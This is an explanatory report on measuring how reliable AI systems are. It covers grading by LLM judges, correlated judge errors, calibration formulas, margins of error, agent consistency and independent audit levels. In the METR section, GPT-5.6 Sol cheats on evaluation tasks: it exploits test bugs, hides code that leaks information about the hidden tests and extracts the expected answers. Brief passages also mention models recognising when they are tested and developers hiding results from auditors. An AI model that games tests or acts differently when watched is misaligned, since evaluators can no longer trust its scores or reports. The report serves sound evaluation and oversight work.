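In ProcessBench, the standard test, a checker must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A checker that accepts every solution gets 0% on the flawed ones and therefore scores 0 overall.

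*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test than ProcessBench, built from 80 recent competition problems. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The best process reward model scored 37.3 on this test, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. GPT-5, used as a general-purpose checker, scored 69.7, or 75.7 when the prompt asked for a verdict on every step. It scored 89.5 when it only had to be right about whether a solution contained any error.

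Weak checkers failed mainly because they accepted almost every step. One solution stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the checker accepted the step without mentioning the gap. Extra reasoning helped gpt-oss-20B, one of the smaller models. Its score for labelling steps rose from 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting to 70.9 at its highest. Majority votes over up to 16 quick attempts barely improved on a single attempt.

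The scores also depend on what counts as a wrong step. Pandit and colleagues count any unsupported step as wrong, along with every step that builds on an earlier mistake. According to *LeanPRM*, ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. A checker trained on one definition will score lower under the other even if it judges the mathematics correctly, so part of the fall from 78.3 to 37.3 may come from the difference in definitions.

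### Grading whole proofs

For whole proofs, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, collected 888 AI-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems and had experts judge each one. The error rates of four judges were:

| Judge | Wrong proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
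| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts had differed. Newer models may also do better.

GPT-5.5 was the strictest of the four. It rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated things like conventional omissions or harmless notation as serious errors. But its acceptance is stronger evidence that a proof is valid. If a proof has an even chance of being valid, acceptance by GPT-5.5 raises that chance to about 75%, compared with about 61% for Claude Opus 4.8.

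A model can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. Of the wrong proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% but matched the experts' analysis on only 55.1%. So about a quarter of its correct rejections would have misdirected someone trying to repair the proof, or left out some of the faults.

Kong and colleagues also trained their own judge and accepted a proof only if all eight of the judge's passes accepted it. On 94 proofs kept out of training, this reduced the false acceptance rate from 23.0% to 15.0% and raised the false rejection rate only from 18.6% to 20.6%. Unanimity works better than a majority because most passes may miss a subtle flaw. If each pass independently has a 30% chance of detecting a flaw, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight detects it, but only a 6% chance that five or more do.

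The passes were far from independent, however. Eight independent passes that each accept 23% of wrong proofs would unanimously accept fewer than one in 100,000. These eight unanimously accepted 15%, presumably because the judge misses some flaws on every pass.

A strict rule suits systems that search for proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* explains that a false acceptance ends the search with an invalid proof, while a false rejection only delays it. In its test, lowering the threshold to 14 of 16 favourable judgements raised the false acceptance rate from about 1% to 17%. Even under the strict rule, a separate jury gave less than full marks to 2 of the 25 accepted proofs.

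Small spot checks do little to rule out such failures. For *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, one author reviewed 10 proofs that a panel of GPT-5.5 judges had accepted and found them all correct. But if a quarter of the accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of 10 would still contain only correct proofs about 6% of the time.

### What sways a judge

Models used as judges may favour work that resembles their own. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. It also caught its own mistakes less often than other models' mistakes. But GPT-5 also caught Gemini's mistakes least often, so they may have been subtler. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader built on OpenAI's o3 that misgraded 28.9% of o3's solutions, a higher share than for the other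 models it graded. But the grader gave too much credit about as often as too little, so this is weak evidence of favouritism.

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. Users can test for this by showing each pair in both orders and discarding verdicts that change. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) instead randomised the order in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. This stops the preference from helping one system on average, but it can still affect individual verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that length and style can also bias a judge. Users can test for a preference for length by padding an answer with repetition and seeing whether its grade rises.

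The trace itself can persuade a judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) calls reasoning a double-edged sword for this reason. It also argues that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to assess the reasoning reliably, because checking many steps usually takes more skill than checking one answer. One precaution is to have the judge solve the problem before it sees the trace. Hiding the trace removes its influence, but then the judge can't catch errors that appear only in the steps.

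### Judges that make the same mistakes

Suppose three judges each accept 20% of wrong outputs. If their errors are independent, all three accept 0.8% of wrong outputs (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If their errors coincide, all three accept the same 20%, so three judges catch no more wrong outputs than one.

A judge model can also share errors with the model whose work it grades. If both simplify fractions by striking out matching digits, the judge will accept 1/4 as the simplified form of 15/45, and adding more judges that make the same mistake will not help.

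Hossain and colleagues measured how much the errors of model judges overlap, using pairs of responses where the better one was already known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better response 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, little better than one judge alone.

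They convert the average correlation ρ among *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

For the three judges, the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open models, with a correlation of 0.21, are equivalent to about 3.5. The formula describes how precisely the judges' votes measure an average, so it does not mean that 3.5 judges could replace the ten.

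A correlation of 0.56 could mean that the three judges in the example act as one judge 56% of the time and independently otherwise. They would then all accept 0.56 × 20% + 0.44 × 0.8%, or about 11.6%, of wrong outputs, which is about 14 times as many as if their errors were fully independent.

Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors less correlated. The correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more overlap within a company, but also that more accurate models share more of their errors. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of strong and weak judges were barely correlated (0.07). Adding five weak judges to six strong ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the best three.

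Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the benchmark, since good judges will all seem to err wherever the reference label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors hardly changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges. But for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time, a few bad labels could make up a large share of the apparent errors.

### Calibrating a judge

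A judge's pass rate usually differs from the true success rate, but an organisation can correct for this if it knows how often the judge errs:

1. People grade a sample that contains plenty of correct and wrong outputs.
2. The judge grades the same sample, which gives its false rejection rate *r* and false acceptance rate *a*.
3. The judge grades a large batch of new outputs and passes a share *p*.

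Let *c* again be the share of outputs that are correct. The correct and wrong outputs that pass add up to *p*:

*p* = *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*a* = *a* + *c*(1 − *r* − *a*)

Solving for *c* gives

*c* = (*p* − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and accepts 70% of the batch overall. Then the share of outputs that are correct is *c* = (0.70 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 0.40/0.65, or about 62%. In a batch of 1,000, about 615 outputs are correct. The judge accepts about 585 of those and about 115 of the 385 wrong ones, for a total of 700.

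The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on disease screening. Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges and add a margin of error. If people graded 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs to estimate *r* and *a*, and the judge then graded 1,000 new ones, the true success rate could plausibly be from 54% to 70%. Grading more outputs with the judge narrows the range only to about 55% to 69%, because *r* and *a* remain uncertain.

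People could have reached the same precision without the judge by grading 200 of the new outputs chosen at random. Lee and colleagues found a similar result with real data. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots, none of seven judges was accurate enough to do better than direct grading with the same human effort, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A calibrated judge can also save effort if an organisation reuses it for many batches and its error rates stay the same.

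The labelled sample doesn't need the same share of correct outputs as the new batch, because the formula uses *r* and *a* separately. For *TCS-BENCH* (2026), for example, experts assembled 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs to develop the judge's instructions. But an organisation should measure the error rates on fresh examples, since a judge will make fewer errors on the examples used to tune it.

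### When the correction fails

The formula becomes unstable when 1 − *r* − *a* is close to zero, because it divides by that number. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used a judge to detect whether traces mentioned a hint. The judge agreed with people 80% of the time, but it recognised only 31% of the traces that mentioned the hint and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. The denominator is therefore 0.31 − 0.11 = 0.20, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected figure.

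A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the formula with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a margin of error that excluded the true difference. The judge could tell right answers from wrong ones moderately well for Qwen but hardly at all for Gemma, so one set of error rates could not be accurate for both.

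Calibrating separately for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the margin of error was too wide to be useful. Another method starts from the human grades for each model and uses the judge only to refine them. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, about 15 points, was too high.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and detected only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. In one batch it reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. Correcting a count of zero with the formula gives an estimate of zero or less.

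The human grades can be wrong too. Experts who graded graph-theory proofs for *GTBench* (2026) agreed with one another only moderately, about as well as they agreed with a model judge. In an audit of step labels for *PRO-Step* (2026), agreement on reasoning steps was barely above chance. If people can't agree on what counts as correct, the calculated error rates depend partly on who did the grading.

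### What model judges are good for

Model judges are cheap and can grade far more than people can. Grading the 2,586 criteria in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* cost $298 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $7.80 with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, but Luna wrongly passed three times as many criteria. A judge can also apply the same guide to every output without getting tired, and its average marks can closely track those of human experts. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a grader's average marks for 14 models had correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with the experts' marks on two sets of proofs. The paper still recommends human verification for individual grades.

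Judges also find errors that people miss. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that when two human graders disagreed about a student's proof, one of them had often overlooked an error. When a model disagreed with the humans, it had often identified real mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the humans did. It also sometimes marked students down for not following the instructor's approach.

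The main objection to using a model as a judge is that a user who can't tell whether an output is right must then ask whether the judge is right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a process reward model is itself a learned checker, as opaque and open to gaming as the learned scorers that rule-based rewards replaced. Calibrating a judge against human grades measures its error rates, but only on outputs that people can grade. Nobody can measure them on outputs too hard for any available expert, which are the ones for which users most need a judge.

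The objection has less force when a person can confirm the judge's findings without trusting the judge. If a model flags a proof for overlooking the case where *m* is even, a mathematician can look for that case. Model judges can also help people decide what to review first. On a set of very hard questions, 8.6% of the answers that the checker in *Theoria* (2026) certified were wrong, compared with 42.5% of those it declined to certify. An organisation with limited time would do well to review the declined answers first, but it should also review a random sample of the certified ones to look for errors the checker missed.

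## Measuring how often a system is right

When nobody can settle whether a particular output is right, the share of similar cases that the system gets right is a starting estimate. It also helps an organisation decide how much the system may do without review. Suppose a company wants to know how often an agent handles customers' refund requests correctly. It can proceed as follows:

1. Define the cases the result should apply to, such as every refund request that arrives in a normal month, including those with no order number.
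2. Draw a random sample of those cases. People who pick cases by hand tend to pick clear ones.
3. Fix the scoring before anyone sees a result. The company has to decide, for example, how to score a correct refund that the agent issued without checking the customer's identity.
4. Run each case several times, because an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next.
5. Report the score with the number of cases, the number of runs and the margin of error.

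Few evaluators follow all of these steps. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. NIST invited comments on the draft until March 2026.

The margin of error depends on which kind of accuracy is being measured. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The company needs generalized accuracy because it wants to predict how the agent will handle next month's requests. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Two models can differ clearly on a fixed benchmark without any clear difference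 in generalized accuracy.

### Sampling error

Say the agent handles 40 of 50 sampled requests correctly, or 80%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a share *p* measured on *n* independent cases:

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] = √(0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.057

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many requests, so 200 requests give a margin of about 5.5 points. A margin of 1 point requires about 6,100 requests.

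The formula is unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that in simulated tests of 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when the score is perfect. If the agent handled 20 of 20 requests correctly, *p* would be 1 and the margin zero, which would imply that the agent never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval instead. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and from 67% to 89% for 40 out of 50.

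Running each case several times reduces the uncertainty that comes from the agent's varying performance on the same case, but not the uncertainty that comes from which cases are in the sample. In an example of Miller's, where a case's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, running every case *K* times multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by (1 + 2/*K*)/3. Compared with one run each on 50 cases, six runs each would therefore reduce the margin of error by a third. Using the same 300 runs on 300 different cases would reduce it by 59%.

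A company comparing two systems should give both the same cases. If one scores 80% and the other 72% on separate samples of 50, the difference of 8 points has a margin of error of about 17 points. If both are tested on the same 50 cases and tend to get the same ones wrong, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the margin falls to about 12 points, which is still too wide to tell which system is better.

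### Related cases count for less

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. If ten requests come from one customer with an unusual contract, an agent that misreads the contract may get all ten wrong, so those ten requests provide little more evidence than one would.

The formula for judges that share mistakes applies here too. If ρ is the correlation between results from the same source, a test with *n* cases in groups of *m* is worth about

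*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent cases. Fifty requests from five customers, with ρ = 0.2, are worth 50/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 18 independent requests. The margin of error on a score of 80% then grows from 11 points to about 19.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by testing a small language model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many variants of each grade-school word problem. Two variants of one problem usually had the same result (ρ was 0.74). When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, one from each of 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. By the formula, those 100 related problems are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. An evaluator who ignored the grouping would have reported the same margin of error in both cases, and with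 ten templates the resulting 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Grouping matters less on SWE-bench Verified, because tasks from the same software project have less in common than variants of one word problem. Even so, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects give an estimate only about as precise as 26 tasks drawn at random. DROP is a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. In data that Miller reports, accounting for the shared passages tripled the margin of error, so the 9,622 questions give about the same precision as 1,000 independent ones.

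A test with only one or two sources has too few to show how much sources differ, so Qiu estimates this from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, the public results of ten other systems predicted the typical increase in spread to within 3% when the tasks came from two or more projects. Individual systems differed more from the prediction, so an evaluator should recalculate ρ once the new system's results are available.

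### What a clean record shows

A company may care less about an agent's average performance than about a rare and costly failure, such as refunding $50,000 instead of $50. If the agent makes no such mistake in 300 independent trials, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still complete 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time.

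If *n* trials produce no failures, they support an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and restricted it to samples of more than 30. Showing that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the company needs about 47,000 trials with no further failure to support the same limit.

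The agent could probably get through 30,000 requests in a few days, but checking the results at ten minutes each would take a person 5,000 hours. A model judge is faster, but one that wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs would raise about 600 false alarms, and a person would have to check each one. Running 300 requests 100 times each instead could miss failures that only unusual requests trigger.

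### Failures too rare to test for

For software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors, a limit of 1 in 10,000 is far too weak. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years to produce a failure.

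They also examined two ways to avoid so much testing. In one, programmers fix each bug they find, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but it would have to run for about 340,000 years before the 23rd bug appeared. A trend seen in common failures also may not continue among extremely rare ones.

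Alternatively, three teams can each write the program, and the system can take a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can't rule out rare shared failures either. If versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing probably won't reveal a shared failure.

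Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could expect to see a failure after about 1.3 years. Many AI systems resemble this case, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether each answer is right often takes much longer than running the program. This is usually the main obstacle with AI outputs too.

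Littlewood finds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Stronger claims need other evidence, such as a proof that covers every input.

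### Succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on eight independent runs in a row. To have a 90% chance of succeeding on all eight, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of single runs.

An average of 90% does not show whether the runs are independent. The agent may have a 90% chance of success on every request, or it may always succeed on nine kinds of request and always fail on the tenth. In the second case, a randomly chosen request that is run eight times has a 90% chance of succeeding every time, and the company can easily deal with the failures by sending the tenth kind to a person. Only repeated runs of the same cases can distinguish these situations.

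Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They gave each task a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four of the five runs, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

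Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. The researchers turned off random word choice in the models where they could, so the variation in those models came from sources such as rounding and server load. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

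Rabanser and colleagues also tested models with tools that failed at random 20% of the time, and with renamed fields and changed date formats. Most models handled these changes well. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more trouble, though newer models generally handled it somewhat better. A customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" should get the same outcome.

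They combined consistency, robustness to such changes and the accuracy of the agents' confidence into one reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. The researchers acknowledge that the score's weights are a matter of judgement. The sample of 26 tasks is also small, since a score of 80% on 26 independent tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points. The study also predates models such as GPT-6 Astra. The low consistency is stronger evidence than the score's slow rise, because it appeared on both benchmarks and does not depend on the weights.

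How much consistency a user needs depends on whether someone reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody reviews its work.

### When the test differs from use

A margin of error accounts for chance in which cases were sampled, but not for differences between the test cases and the cases in actual use, called *distribution shift*. Suppose the agent handles 95% of routine requests correctly and 60% of unusual ones. If 10% of the test cases are unusual, it scores 91.5%. If a change in the company's refund policy then makes half of all requests unusual, the same agent's accuracy drops to 77.5%. The company could have predicted this drop by scoring the two kinds of request separately and weighting each score by that kind's expected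 share of requests. It couldn't have done so if the test contained no unusual requests.

The way an evaluator draws a sample can produce a similar error. When Qiu chose SWE-bench projects at random and took the same number of tasks from each, the average score was 3 to 4 points below the score on the whole benchmark, because small projects counted as much as large ones.

A score is also misleading if the system's training data included the test questions, which is called *contamination*. A model that has memorised the answers to 20 of 100 questions and can solve 60% of the rest will score 68% on the test, but only 60% on new questions. GPT-5.2's recall of the `edit_only` parameter shows how knowledge from training helps a model pass.

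One protection is to keep the test secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST began testing models on data that developers cannot access. Another is to use questions that nobody had answered when training ended. Epoch AI tests models on open mathematical problems left by Paul Erdős. By the end of October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of these problems, all after the latest published training cutoff among the tested models. A model can't have memorised a solution that did not exist when it was trained, though it may have learned useful partial results.

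Even unseen questions can have wrong answers in the answer key. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the 12 June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. Scores from before and after the update are therefore not directly comparable.

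Wrong answer keys lower the scores of good systems and can hide differences between them. If 30% of the keys are wrong and no system matches a wrong key, systems that solve 90% and 60% of the problems will score 63% and 42%, so a gap of 30 points shrinks to 21. Adding more questions from the same source would narrow the margin of error but leave the scores wrong. If a system scores above 70% on such a test, the evaluator should suspect that it had access to the key.

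τ-bench had the same problem on a larger scale. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, which is why Rabanser and colleagues used only 26. On the full set, the agents' confidence in their own answers looked less accurate, since an agent that solves a task and is rightly confident seems overconfident when the key is wrong.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. This doesn't show that the model performed differently as a result. But if a system takes more care when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how often it is right in ordinary use. The company can make the test harder to recognise by building it from past requests in their usual format, and can compare the score with the results of checks on real work.

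### One model, three scores

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, its intermediate submissions concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

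The estimate depends on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated:

| Attempts with cheating count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No result, and METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR's standard method counts the attempts as failures, which suits a user who needs the task done within the rules. This may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The Decoder reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take people 16 hours or more.

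METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its own count of cheating may also be wrong, because it counted any cheating it missed as success, and because the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

Fixing the rule in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing the most flattering figure afterwards, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about what the model can do. When the choice matters this much, readers learn more from seeing all the figures than from any one of them.

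### Checking a system in use

A test before release can't show how a system will perform after its users, tools or instructions change. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps and open questions in how organisations monitor systems after release. NIST, which published the report, considers this monitoring crucial, including tracking incidents and studying systems in the field.

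The simplest method is a random spot check. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a month, and a person checks 200 chosen at random and finds 10 wrong. The estimated error rate is 5%, and the Wilson interval runs from about 2.7% to 9%, so the agent probably got between 270 and 900 of the month's requests wrong. If the rate stays at 5%, fewer than 3% of months will produce 17 or more errors in the sample, so the company could treat 17 or more as a sign that something has changed. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the sample would reach 17 errors in about 80% of months.

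The company should also log every failure that customers or staff report, but it can't calculate an error rate from the log, because customers complain about refunds that are too small and rarely about those that are too large. The log is better for finding new kinds of failure, which the company can then add to its tests. Comparing the log with the spot checks also shows which failures go unreported.

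To use reviewers' time well, the company can have the agent attach a confidence score to each output and send the least confident cases to a person. Before relying on the scores, it should test them on cases with known answers. An invented set of 1,000 results might look like this:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
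| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Scores are *calibrated* if they match the share of right answers, so that 80% of the outputs with 80% confidence are right. Here the agent is overconfident by 5, 10 and 10 points, an average of 7 points when weighted by the number of cases. The company can correct for this by reading "95%" as 90%, as long as it repeats the test from time to time.

Calibration alone doesn't make the scores useful for choosing which cases to review. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are all the same, so they can't help rank cases for review. Useful scores also have *discrimination*, meaning that right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. To measure discrimination, the company can pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the right answer has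 the higher score, counting ties as half. The result for the table is 71%, compared with 50% for chance.

If a person reviews the 400 cases with 80% confidence or less and corrects every mistake, the share of wrong outputs falls from 20% to 6%. If the reviewer catches only 70% of those mistakes, the share falls to about 10%. All 60 mistakes among the cases with 95% confidence remain either way, so the spot checks have to include those cases too.

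Rabanser and colleagues tested calibration and discrimination by asking agents to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. An agent's stated confidence may be right on average but still be a poor guide to which outputs a person should check.

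## Independent audit of a developer's claims

A company can spot-check an agent on its own requests, but it can't check most of the developer's published claims about the agent, because the evidence is in the developer's records. Suppose a developer tests an agent on 20 separate samples of 50 cases and publishes only the best score. If the agent's true accuracy is 80%, the best score will typically be about 90%. Customers see only that score, but an auditor who can read the developer's test logs will also find the other 19.

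In an *independent audit*, a party that did not build the system examines the developer's claims with access to evidence the public lacks. This evidence may include unreleased versions of the model, logs of failed runs, and training records that show whether the model had seen the test questions. The auditor should have no stake in the result. The developer's own staff have the same access, but their employer profits from a good result.

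The five physicists OpenAI convened for its Yang–Mills proof checked a single output. An auditor might instead examine whether a system's published error rate is accurate, or whether a company's staff follow its rules for releasing models. Neither audit can show that a particular answer is right, but an audit may be the only way to find out whether a published error rate can be trusted.

### How an audit proceeds

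Suppose a developer advertises a refund agent as "98% accurate", and a large retailer wants an audit before buying it. The audit could go as follows:

1. State the claim precisely. "98% accurate" might become "version 4.2, with the instructions and tools that customers get, pays the right amount on at least 98% of requests like those received in June".
2. Agree on access. The auditor asks for that exact version, the logs of every earlier test, and a way to search the training data for the test cases. The audit report will list anything the developer refuses.
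3. Choose the tests. The auditor, not the developer, picks the cases, fixes the scoring in advance and keeps the cases secret.
4. Secure the evidence. The auditor copies the logs before anyone can edit them, and confirms that the version under test is the one on sale.
5. Let the auditor publish. Both sides agree beforehand what the developer may black out, and the fee doesn't depend on the result.
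6. Repeat after changes. A new model, a new tool or a looser filter can make the old result wrong.

METR (2026) followed part of this procedure when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, poses a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic shared non-public material with METR, which published one review of the report as first received and another that accounted for expected changes. An appendix explains how the two reviews differ, so readers can see how METR's opinion changed. The claim didn't cover more capable models, which needed a new review. By 5 November, METR had published its review of the same section in Anthropic's August report.

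### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, researchers who want such audits to become routine proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that develop the most capable models. At each level the auditor gets more access than at the one before and takes less on trust:

| Level | Typical length | Access added at this level | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, its reasoning traces, some internal documents | Most of the company's statements about itself |
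| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Samples of training and test logs, part of the training data, records of decisions, interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model, all training data, internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
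| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, unannounced visits | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks |

The developer that published the best of 20 scores could probably mislead an AAL-1 auditor, who relies heavily on what the developer says. An AAL-2 auditor reads samples of the test logs and repeats some of the tests. The proposal lists cherry-picked results among the faults this level can detect. If the developer had deleted the other 19 results and told its staff to deny that they existed, an AAL-2 auditor might still miss them. An AAL-3 auditor watches the tests as they take place, and so would have a better chance of catching the omission.

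The researchers also warn that an accurate audit of one system can lead to wrong conclusions about the company. A developer may have a well-controlled public model and a riskier internal one with wider permissions. It may also change a filter after the audit, or combine individually safe models into an unsafe agent. The researchers therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

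Auditing practice fell well short of this when the researchers surveyed it in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Evaluations were usually one-off, and few covered anything beyond the model. The researchers counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the time, they considered AAL-3 very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 infeasible.

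The proposed levels describe access and effort. Nobody has yet measured how often an auditor at each level accepts a false claim, so "high assurance" doesn't correspond to a known false acceptance rate.

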